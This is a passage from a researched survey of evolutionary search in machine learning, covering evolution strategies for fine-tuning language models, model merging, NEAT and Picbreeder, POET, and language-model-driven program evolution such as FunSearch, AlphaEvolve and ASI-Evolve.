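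Reinforcement learning gets round this by varying a network's actions and making the successful ones more likely. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could be a practical alternative. Using 1,440 processor cores, they took ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk. Their method did better than a standard reinforcement-learning method on 23 Atari games and worse on 28, though it needed three to ten times as much data to reach similar performance. Its main attraction was that it suited parallel computing. Machines that share random seeds can recreate one another's random changes to the weights, so they only have to exchange scores.

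Researchers at Uber got similar results that year with a simple genetic algorithm, which mutated networks of about four million weights and used no crossover. On some Atari games, even random search beat a leading gradient-based method, which suggests those games were easier than people had thought. Another Uber team trained an image classifier with about three million weights and found that an evolution strategy could approximate gradient descent if the population was large enough. None of these results displaced gradient descent, and language models soon had a thousand times as many weights.

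### Thirty copies of a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it for particular tasks, often with reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy that changed every weight, using only 30 copies of the model per step.

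Their main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods, on seven models. Four of them show the range:

| Model, with billions of weights | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO, better of two settings | Evolution strategy |
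|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy did best on all seven. Every method had the same number of training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model but used one set of evolution settings throughout. They also fine-tuned a model to give short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. When trained with the evolution strategy, it did not, even without a penalty.

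Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made much larger populations affordable. Normally each copy needs its own noise for every weight. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for a whole layer by multiplying two thin lists of random numbers:

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^{\top}$$

With *r* = 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 layer requires 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each copy's noise is very restricted, although the average over many copies is not. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that at this width the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate.

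EGGROLL raised a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. A 14-billion-weight model improved from 13% to 30% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition, but only from 11% to 13% on a third set. These were recurrent models, which suit the method because they leave more memory for extra copies. On the more common Transformer models, Sarkar and colleagues report performance similar to GRPO's, so the large margin on Countdown may not be typical.

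In 2026 Kaya and Hashemi improved the method by testing each direction once instead of twice, using the rest of the population as the comparison. Given equal time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none, on models of up to 14 billion weights.

### Whether pretraining had already supplied the parts

According to the error formula, with 7 billion weights and 30 directions, the error should be about 15,000 times as large as the slope, which makes these results look impossible. A likely explanation is that most of the error doesn't affect the score. If a score depended on only 20 combinations of weights, noise in every other direction would leave it unchanged, and 30 copies would be a reasonable number. Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

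In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested how little search is needed to improve a pretrained model. They made thousands of copies of a model, added different random noise to the weights of each, kept the 50 that did best on training questions and answered new questions by a vote among those 50. There was no second generation. With equal computation for training, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy on models of up to 8 billion weights. On 200 processors, it brought a 7-billion-weight model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

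Voting accounts for much of this. The best single copy did much worse than the group, and the other methods reached about 79% on Countdown when they also used voting. But voting does not easily explain the differences between models. Random guessing failed on a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, helped only slightly at 0.5 billion, and began to work well at around 1.5 billion. On networks without pretraining, scores stayed near zero at every size.

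A toy experiment by Gan and Isola shows that pretraining affects whether adding noise to a network's weights can improve it. They trained a small network to continue curves, then added noise to its weights and looked for copies that continued a straight line well. Without training, the noise hardly changed the curves. After training on waves, lines, steps and other shapes, different noise produced different kinds of continuation, some close to the line. After training on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and noise couldn't improve it.

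So the noise seems to select among behaviours the network can already nearly produce. The circuits that Parter and colleagues evolved had similar switches, but gradient descent, rather than evolution, organised the language models.

Some of the gain from selecting random weight changes comes only from better formatting. On school mathematics questions, the voting copies of a 3-billion-weight model scored 86.7%. Of this, 12.3 percentage points came from questions the original model got wrong, and 19 from questions it answered correctly in a format the marking program rejected. Useful random changes may also be less common in other models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 random changes to each. In 12 of them, at least some of the 20 best changes still helped on new questions, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did.

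A poorly chosen test can make gains look more general than they are. In *Evolutionary System 2 Reasoning*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) evolved a 7-billion-weight model separately on each of 15 visual puzzles and report that it acquired powerful reasoning ability. But the fitness function appears to have measured how close each copy of the model came to the correct answer for the same puzzle it was evolved on. Copies could therefore get closer to that answer over the generations without learning anything general. Even so, the model answered only 3 of the 15 puzzles perfectly.

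Evolving weights doesn't require pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues also evolved a small language model from scratch, using whole-number arithmetic that ordinary backpropagation can't handle. With 1,048,576 copies per step, the model predicted text slightly better than a Transformer of similar dimensions trained by plain gradient descent, at 3.40 bits per character against 3.58 (lower is better). However, it took about 180 times as many processor-hours to train, and plain gradient descent is a weak baseline because Transformers normally need a more refined version of it. With only two copies per step, the evolved model did much worse.

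This fits the argument for reusable parts, because changing weights at random takes little compute when working structure is already there and a great deal when it isn't. But a pretrained network's abilities overlap in the same weights, and nobody can call one of them by name from elsewhere, as they could a function in a library.

### Moving whole layers between models

Model merging comes closer to treating pieces of networks as parts. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI wanted a model that could do mathematics in Japanese. They started with three models of the same architecture, one good at Japanese and two good at mathematics in English. The best of the three scored 30% on Japanese mathematics questions.

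An evolutionary search then combined them in two ways. The first mixed the models' weights, with the search setting how much each model contributed at each layer, and reached 52%. The second kept the weights unchanged and searched for a route through the models' layers, so that text might pass through several layers of one model and then some of another. It reached 36%. Using both methods together gave 55%.

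The search was small because it adjusted a short list of mixing proportions and layer choices instead of billions of weights. Each mutation therefore moved a lot of working structure. But moving whole layers intact, the purest form of reuse, gave the smallest gain. A layer is tuned to the kind of signal its old neighbour produced, so Akiba's team had to let the search rescale the signals passing between layers. Without rescaling, performance fell sharply. Biological parts tolerate new neighbours better. For example, nerves and blood vessels adjust to a longer bone.

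In 2025 another Sakana AI team also let the boundaries between the merged pieces evolve, instead of using whole layers as the pieces. Their method doesn't need a list of the parts in advance, just as the duplication that let Lenski's bacteria use citrate didn't.

### Genomes that describe patterns

The evolution strategies above use a direct encoding, with one inherited number per weight. If a network needs the same circuit in a hundred places, evolution has to find it separately for each place. An indirect encoding describes a pattern once and uses it to fill in many weights.

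Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen laid the groundwork in 2002 with NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. It starts with very simple networks. One mutation adds a connection, and another puts a new neuron in the middle of an existing connection. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1 and the one leaving it keeps the old weight, so the network behaves much as before and later mutations can build on the change. NEAT also numbers each new connection when it first appears, so crossover can match connections with the same origin. This avoids much of the context problem that hurt crossover in program trees. Networks compete mainly with similar ones, which gives a new structure time to improve before it has to beat established designs.

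In 2007 Stanley added an encoding called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. To draw a picture, a CPPN takes the coordinates of each point and outputs that point's brightness. If one of its neurons computes a bell curve centred on the middle of the picture, the left and right sides match. If another computes a wave, the picture repeats in stripes, and changing the width of the wave changes every stripe together.

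A CPPN can also build a neural network by taking the coordinates of two neurons and outputting the weight between them. Fully connecting 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 requires a million weights, but a CPPN with a few dozen connections can set them all. A small mutation to the CPPN can therefore change many weights at once, much like a mutation in a gene that controls many others.

In 2011 Jeff Clune and colleagues found that the encoding's advantage shrank as they made problems less regular, because it is poor at making exceptions to its patterns. They got better results by evolving the pattern first and then changing individual weights directly. A CPPN also reuses structure only within one network and doesn't store the pattern for later problems.

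### Picbreeder and what selection leaves inside a network

Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group launched in 2008, let visitors breed pictures drawn by CPPNs. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from a screen of variants, and the site produced mutated offspring of those pictures. Anyone could publish a picture, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. The first pictures were simple blobs and gradients, but people ended up with recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars.

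Picbreeder users rarely reached an image by a direct route. Stanley evolved a picture of a car from an alien face that another user had bred, and the eyes became the wheels. A search that rewarded resemblance to a car would not have rewarded the face. When Brian Woolley and Stanley later ran an automated search with finished Picbreeder images as targets, it usually failed to reproduce them, although users had bred the originals with the same kind of mutation.

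In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Joel Lehman and Stanley took the evolved network for a Picbreeder skull and used gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape to draw the same skull. The two pictures were almost identical. They then changed the weights of each network one at a time. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might open the mouth or close an eye while the rest of the face stayed sensible. Similar changes to the trained network warped the picture in ways that made no sense for a face. They called the trained network's internal organisation a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that it splits one idea across several places and mixes unrelated ideas together.

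Both networks draw the skull perfectly, but only the Picbreeder network is a good starting point for evolving other faces. A network can therefore be well adapted without being very evolvable. Some of the Picbreeder network's weights had come to control whole features, like the switches in Parter's circuits.

The comparison doesn't show that mutation produces better structure than gradient descent. Picbreeder's networks also started small and grew, had no fixed target, and passed through many forms that people found interesting, while the second network learned a single picture. Woolley and Stanley had already found that evolution towards a fixed target tended to produce poorer internal structure than Picbreeder, which suggests that the target may explain much of the difference. The evidence is also limited to a few pictures and tiny networks. Kumar and his colleagues suspect that large language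 models have the same weakness, but training on varied data may reduce it, and the success of random noise in pretrained models suggests that their internal structure can't be entirely fractured.

### Novelty search

Picbreeder relied on people to decide what was worth keeping. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, introduced in 2008, replaces them with a formula. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from those already seen:

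$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the *k* candidates whose behaviour is most similar to that of *x*, from the current population and an archive of earlier novel candidates. In a simulated maze, the distance between two robots' behaviours might be the distance between the points where they stopped. Lehman and Stanley built a maze in which heading straight for the exit led into dead ends. Evolution solved it in 3 of 40 runs when selecting for closeness to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when selecting for novelty.

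The maze's walls helped novelty search by limiting where robots could stop. When the researchers opened the maze to the empty space outside, robots could be novel by wandering in new directions, and the search rarely found the exit. Novelty search also requires the experimenter to choose which differences count as novel, and the environment stays the same.

### POET: walkers and courses that evolve together

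In 2019 Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley at Uber introduced POET, which evolves simulated two-legged walkers together with the obstacle courses they have to cross. It is the most direct test in this section of whether earlier experiments stalled because their environments were fixed.

A course is a short list of numbers, such as the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and steps, and the roughness of the ground. A walker is a small neural network that senses the ground ahead and moves four joints. POET starts with one walker on nearly flat ground and then repeats three operations:

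1. It mutates the courses of walkers that are doing well enough. A new course joins the system only if an existing walker finds it neither too easy nor hopeless, and courses unlike earlier ones get priority.
2. It improves each walker on its own course, using an evolution strategy.
3. It regularly tries walkers on one another's courses, both as they are and after a little training there. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

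POET keeps about 20 courses active and retires the oldest to make room. Its rule for accepting new courses works like the minimal criterion in Chromaria, with an upper limit added.

On the flat course, one of the original walkers learned to drag itself along on one knee, then stopped improving. A copy transferred to a new course with small stumps, where kneeling no longer worked, learned to stand up. When an upright descendant was later transferred back to the flat course, it outperformed the kneeling walker and replaced it. More training on flat ground alone had not produced an upright gait.

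Wang's team then took some of the courses that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same evolution strategy. This failed badly on the hardest courses. In one case the walker learned to stop at the edge of a gap, because falling in carried a larger penalty than standing still. The team also tried training new walkers on a series of courses, each a little harder than the last, that led up to a target course. This worked for some of the easier targets but none of the hardest.

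All these experiments mutated the walkers in the same way, so weights were not too low-level a unit of variation for evolving walkers that could cross the hardest courses. But a changing environment wasn't enough by itself. When Wang's team turned off transfers and left everything else running, POET no longer solved any courses in its hardest category. It needed to reuse walkers that had evolved for other problems. POET reused complete controllers rather than parts of them, and it had to retrain them after moving them. Its population is still a kind of library, and this is one of the few experiments that switched off reuse but kept the changing problems and the unit of variation.

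### How POET ran out of courses

POET's original courses could vary only in a few listed ways. The walker's legs can cross only so wide a gap, so POET would eventually run out of passable courses that were really new. In 2020 Wang and colleagues introduced an improved version that uses a CPPN to draw the ground as a curve instead of building courses from a list of obstacles.

The old measure of difference between courses compared their obstacle numbers. The new one tests all the walkers on each course and ranks them. Two courses count as similar if the walkers rank in the same order on both, however different the courses look. If walkers that usually do badly do well on a course, it poses a new kind of problem.

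They also proposed a running total to show whether the system had stalled. It counts courses that were new and suitably difficult when they appeared and that some walker later solved. The total began to level off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET, but it was still rising in the improved version when the experiment ended at 60,000.

This is better evidence of continuing progress than the colour groups in Chromaria, because a walker must be able to learn to cross each new course. But it doesn't measure whether the walkers' abilities kept growing more broadly. Wang's team had raised the limit on what could evolve, but hadn't removed it. The new encoding can draw any outline of ground, but it can't add a door, a tool or another walker, and the walker's body never changes.

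### A genome much smaller than the brain

When a POET walker moves to another course, it keeps all its weights, and with them everything it has learned. Animals can't inherit knowledge this way because of what the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He showed the size of this bottleneck with simple arithmetic in 2019.

A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with perhaps 1,000 connections, so about $10^{14}$ connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, because $2^{37}$ is a little more than $10^{11}$. A complete wiring list would therefore need about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits. The human genome has about $3\times10^9$ letters of two bits each, or $6\times10^9$ bits, so the list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in it.

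The genome must instead contain rules that produce the wiring, much as a CPPN does, and Zador argues that this limit may be useful. Short rules can't record the details of one situation, so they may favour circuits that work in many. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the idea by making a small "genomic" network generate the weights of a larger one. They compressed the larger network by a factor of hundreds, and it still performed well before any learning of its own. On more complex problems, the compressed description also helped it learn new tasks. They trained the small network with gradient descent, so the results support the encoding but don't show that mutation could find such a network.

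Evolving a network's weights directly is like evolving a genome that lists every connection in an adult brain. No animal with a large brain has such a genome, so evolving weights this way is not a fair comparison with biological evolution.

### Evolution as a search for ways to learn

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) makes a broader version of this point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the range of human abilities. Byrnes compares the genome to the code that a programmer writes to train a neural network, and training to learning within one lifetime. He thinks this is better than comparing training to evolution, as people often do because both involve an outer process that shapes an inner one. On his view, evolution searched for a learning algorithm, and humans learn almost everything they know as adults during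 their own lifetimes.

He expects people to write that algorithm themselves. He argues that automated search works best for things that are quick to test and too complicated to design by hand, such as the weights of an image classifier. Learning algorithms are slow to test, since each has to learn something first, and they use fairly simple principles. If each candidate had to build up knowledge for months before anyone could score it, a search would get through only a few dozen. That might be enough to tune a few settings but not to invent the algorithm. Programmers would get further by working out what went wrong in each result.

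Commenters challenged this with examples of automated search, including AutoML-Zero and a 2021 search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Byrnes's reply amounted to Deutsch's objection about the programmer's knowledge. He said that the Co-Reyes search had chosen one missing formula for a large program that people had written. By his calculation, the formula contained at most 104 bits of information, and the researchers had deliberately defined the options so that known methods were among them.

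A second, stronger reply is that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Nobody designed that ability, so gradient descent seems to have produced a learning algorithm while optimizing for something else. Byrnes accepts that the model learns in a limited sense, but he doubts that it can keep building new ideas on top of old ones unless something also updates its weights. A commenter suggested that a model could write what it learns to an external memory instead. Another agreed that searching for the whole algorithm seemed to require a lot of compute, but thought it might raise the total from $10^{28}$ operations to $10^{33}$ rather than make the search infeasible.

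The disagreement matters here because it concerns what evolution should vary. If Byrnes is right, experiments that evolve weights have mostly imitated learning, and we can infer little about evolution from a failure to match gradient descent. A search over training code, with a full round of learning before each test, would imitate biological evolution more closely. Evolution had time for this because billions of animals lived in parallel.

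One commenter proposed making the search more efficient by letting offspring copy parts of a parent's learned brain as well as its learning algorithm. Life has no direct equivalent, and each generation would start with knowledge that had already been tested. Byrnes objected that if people had designed neither the algorithm nor the way it stores knowledge, they might not be able to tell the two apart. The search might then overwrite knowledge instead of changing the algorithm, or preserve a faulty part of the algorithm as if it were knowledge.

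## Language models that propose the mutations: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Byrnes expected programmers to beat automated search because they can work out what went wrong with each attempt. Since 2022, researchers have tried to build some of that skill into the search by having a language model write the mutations. Random edits usually break a program, but a model trained on large amounts of human code usually returns something that runs. Its edits can be as large as a new function or a different algorithm.

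### From random edits to informed ones

Joel Lehman, Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2022 as Evolution through Large Models. They trained a language model on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short message describing it. Given a program and a message, the model could propose the kind of edit a programmer might make. In one test, the team put bugs into a short parity program. As the number of bugs grew, random mutation soon had almost no chance of fixing them, while the model's success rate fell much more slowly.

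They then evolved Python programs that build simulated walking robots out of masses and springs. From a few simple handwritten programs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working ones. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) call the language models in this system "intelligent mutation operators", but note that such systems do not rewrite their own method of improvement.

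In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which evolves one function inside an otherwise fixed program. Their best-known result is for an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, which makes 6,561 points. The task is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. The fixed program went through the points in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line. FunSearch evolved the function that set the priorities and found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

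Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
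| Do better language models help? | No | Yes |

AutoML-Zero's largest searches tested trillions of programs, though on different problems from those given to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Proposing a change with a language model takes far more computation than making a random edit, even before counting the model's training. But because the model's proposals usually work, it is practical to spend hours testing each one.

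### How AlphaEvolve works

Suppose the task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A programmer could start with a 5 by 5 grid of circles of radius 0.1 and fit a circle of radius 0.041 into one of the gaps, for a score of 2.541. The programmer marks the code that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluator, which checks that the circles fit without overlapping and returns the total. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

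1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs that have done well.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add equations, code or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a stretch of existing code and its replacement. If the program is short, the model can rewrite all of it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator, often with quick tests first so that it can drop bad programs early.
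5. It stores promising new programs in the database with their scores.

In the circle problem, one edit might replace the grid with a call to a standard optimisation routine that adjusts all 26 circles together. Random changes to single instructions would almost never produce a correct call of this kind. The language model determines the size of each edit, which can change anything from one number to a whole algorithm.

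The extra programs in the prompt also allow a kind of crossover, in which the language model can take an idea from one program and rewrite it to suit another. This avoids the loss of context that hurt branch-swapping in program trees.

The database draws on two older methods for keeping a population varied. One divides the population into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. This slows the kind of takeover that hurt the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a long program can survive without outscoring the short ones.

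AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions in its prompts, which it keeps in a separate database. This is self-improvement in a limited sense, because the instructions help determine what mutations the model proposes.

### What it found in 2025

Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Some methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices, where the savings build up. AlphaEvolve set new records for 14 sizes of matrix:

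| Matrices | Fewest multiplications before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |

AlphaEvolve found these methods indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for them. It started with a standard search program and improved it over 15 mutations. The changes included random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the answer towards whole or half values. Many of the techniques were familiar to machine-learning researchers, so much of the novelty lies in how AlphaEvolve combined them. For some sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

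AlphaEvolve also searched for solutions to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 non-overlapping spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. It also packed 26 circles into a unit square with radii that sum to 2.6358, up from the previous record of 2.634. Most of the new results came from problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to present them to AlphaEvolve.

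For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs, each of which had a limited time to improve on the best answer so far. The early successful programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and the later ones at fine adjustments. The evaluator stayed the same, but each success left the next program with an answer that was harder to improve.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. It also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's mutations, the system had slightly sped up the training of its own mutation operator. This feedback is weak, because halving the training time would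 take 69 such reductions in a row, and faster training doesn't by itself make the model better at proposing edits.

### Later versions and the 26 circles

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Tao co-wrote, extended the mathematical work to 67 problems and in some cases turned answers for particular sizes into general formulas. By 2026 researchers were adapting AlphaEvolve to more specialised engineering. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for example, applies it to computing on encrypted data. Others built open versions. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With the same budget, it also outperforms two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems.

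The circle problem became a common test for these systems:

| System | Language model | Rounds to best score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 | 460 | 2.6343 |
| SkyDiscover | GPT-5 | 89 | 2.6360 |
| ASI-Evolve | GPT-5-mini | 17 | 2.6360 |
| Codex, a coding agent used alone | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2.6359 |

The rounds are not equivalent, because a coding agent can write, run and debug several programs before it submits one. Still, Codex had no archive or purpose-built selection procedure, and it got almost exactly the same score as the evolutionary systems. The scores are now so close that this problem is no longer a good test of which system is better. Newer models may also have seen AlphaEvolve's published solution during training.

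### What the evolutionary part contributes

Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that kept giving the language model the same starting program. With equal computation, this version did worse on both the matrix multiplication and touching-spheres problems. Results also got worse when they removed the background information from the prompt, stopped evolving the instructions, used only a small language model, or allowed changes to just one function.

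Building on earlier successes therefore helps. But the repeated-sampling version couldn't build on anything, so it had little chance of finding a program that needed 15 successive changes. A tougher comparison would keep only the best program and ask the model to improve it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gideoni and colleagues showing that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems. So the evidence for accumulating changes is stronger than the evidence for using islands or elaborate archives.

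Pelleriti's team looked at how the improvements arose. They collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each from four open systems, using five language models on six mathematical problems and ten from programming contests. A language model then labelled each edit by type.

The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings. The type most likely to raise the score made the program use an outside software library. The odds of improvement were 3.58 times as high for these edits and 1.55 times as high for changes to a program's overall structure. Because a library is working code that people have already written, this result supports the idea that reusable parts help, but only tentatively. There were just 104 such edits, and this was the one category where the labels failed a check against human judgement.

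The searches also wasted a lot of effort. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added to a program were exact copies of lines its lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Only a few edits contributed to the final result. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was typically six steps in mathematics and four in the contests.

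Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether breakthroughs depended on luck. They took 36 breakthroughs and gave a language model the original prompt for each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically achieved 76% of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from what the search had already put in the prompt rather than from a lucky mutation.

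They also measured how much evolution added beyond choosing better numbers. If a program has structure $s_0$ and adjustable numbers θ, the tuning gap is

$$\Delta(s_0)=f^{*}_{\text{evo}}-\max_{\theta} f\big(s_0(\theta)\big)$$

The first term is the best score of the full evolutionary run, and the second is the best score from adjusting only the numbers in one program. A large positive gap between them means evolution found a better structure. The team took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numbers with an ordinary optimisation method that ran just 24 tests. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program of the full run. In one geometry problem, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 iterations and tuning reached 0.886, a gap of −0.365.

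The programs they tuned had already evolved, so the result doesn't show that tuning can replace evolution. It suggests that the useful changes in structure came early, and that the language model then used many proposals to do what tuning does better with much less compute. Some apparent stalls in these systems may be similar, with new structures rare and most of the compute going to small adjustments.

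### Restarting a search that has gone flat

If the search procedure causes a stall, changing the procedure should restart progress. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system, AEvo, in which a language model reads the history of the search and edits the search procedure, or a coding agent's instructions and tools, instead of proposing the next candidate. The search runs for a while with these changes before the model intervenes again.

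In one task, the systems had to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. Each could use up to 100 rounds, and the table gives the best of three runs:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents, whose agents can edit their own code | 3,015 | 7,086 |
| OpenEvolve | 2,464 | 2,411 |
| Coding agent alone | 1,667 | 1,615 |
| AEvo, editing a search procedure | – | 1,803 |
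| AEvo, steering a coding agent | 1,138 | 1,519 |

OpenEvolve and HyperAgents tended to plateau once their methods for choosing and changing programs stopped producing useful candidates, while AEvo often resumed progress after an edit. In a separate visual-puzzle example, AEvo got past one plateau by discarding old feedback and sampling more varied alternatives, but its next two revisions made the results worse.

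This is good evidence that a fixed procedure can cause a stall, since the evaluator and the available language models were the same. But Claude Code, the coding agent used alone, beat AEvo's edited procedure, so a flexible agent may matter more than edits to the search. AEvo also slowed down eventually, and another 100 rounds cut its best result only from 1,138 to 1,121 cycles. On two standard benchmarks, AEvo cost about three times as much per round as the fixed procedures, so comparing them over the same number of rounds gives AEvo a larger budget.

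### ASI-Evolve: searching for better AI components

AlphaEvolve made Gemini's existing training run faster. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) searched for better network architectures, training data and learning algorithms. Testing one candidate can require training a whole model, so the system can tolerate far fewer failures than a search for circle packings can.

ASI-Evolve therefore starts with a knowledge base of advice taken from research papers. For architectures, the knowledge base contained about 150 entries from 100 papers. After each test, a language model called the analyzer reads the detailed results and writes a short report, which the system stores for later rounds.

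| What evolved | Comparison | Comparison's score | Best evolved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DeltaNet, designed by people | 51.04 | 52.01 |
| Training data | The same collection before cleaning | 40.17 | 44.13 |
| Learning algorithm | GRPO | 20.00 | 31.67 |

The first two rows are averages over many benchmarks, and the third is the score on a 2024 mathematics competition. Over 1,773 rounds, the system found 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet in medium-sized tests. Xu and colleagues trained five of them at a larger size, where they beat DeltaNet by 0.07 to 0.97 points. Mamba2, a recent human design, beat it by 0.34. In the data experiment, another collection prepared by people scored 42.42, so the system's lead over the best human effort was 1.71 points. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain in the last row amounts to three or four more correct answers.

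These results are modest but cover parts of AI development that are expensive to test. Xu and colleagues also traced 51.7% of all the architectures to ideas in the knowledge base, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to neither, which they counted as novel. Among the 105 successful architectures, the share from experience rose to 44.8% and the novel share fell to 6.6%. Ideas the system had already tested apparently led to success more often than new ones.

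On the circle problem, they removed each addition in turn. Without the knowledge base, the search started slowly but later closed much of the gap. Without the analyzer, it started well but then went a long time without improving. This suggests that the supplied knowledge mainly helps early on, while learning from its own results keeps the search improving. However, they ran each version only three times, and a language model contains a lot of information about packing circles even when the knowledge base is empty.

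Xu Weixian, who led the work on ASI-Evolve, said in an interview quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* that "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans". The system improved parts of AI systems, but Xu and colleagues do not report using any of those parts to build a better model for writing its proposals, the model that serves as its mutation operator.

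### How close this comes to Lenat's idea

Lenat imagined mutations guided by rules about which earlier changes had worked. Language models come close to this in effect, because their training included vast numbers of programs and techniques that people found worth keeping. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model switches a program to a different training method and adds the explanation that the new one is generally better, which is advice Eurisko might have stored as a heuristic.

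In Lenat's scheme, though, a lineage's successes and failures kept changing the rules. AlphaEvolve's language models have fixed weights during a run, and their programming knowledge comes mostly from people. The database is the part of its library that grows. ASI-Evolve's results suggest that a system can make good use of such a record, since its successful architectures relied more on its own experiments than its architectures in general did.

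AlphaEvolve keeps a separate database for each problem. A new problem starts with whatever program the user supplies, so code that evolved for packing circles is not automatically available for arranging spheres. Koza's subroutines were also limited to the problem they evolved on. DreamCoder carried its new functions over to later problems, but it started without the large vocabulary that a language model provides.

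Training the language model on the results would come closer to Lenat's idea. In 2022, Lehman's team fine-tuned their model on its own successful edits and found that it then proposed better ones. Novikov and colleagues mention a later system by Anja Surina and colleagues that keeps fine-tuning its model as the search runs. They say the benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale need more investigation. Running a second copy with its learning frozen, as in the experiment suggested for Eurisko, would show whether the gains carry over to new problems.

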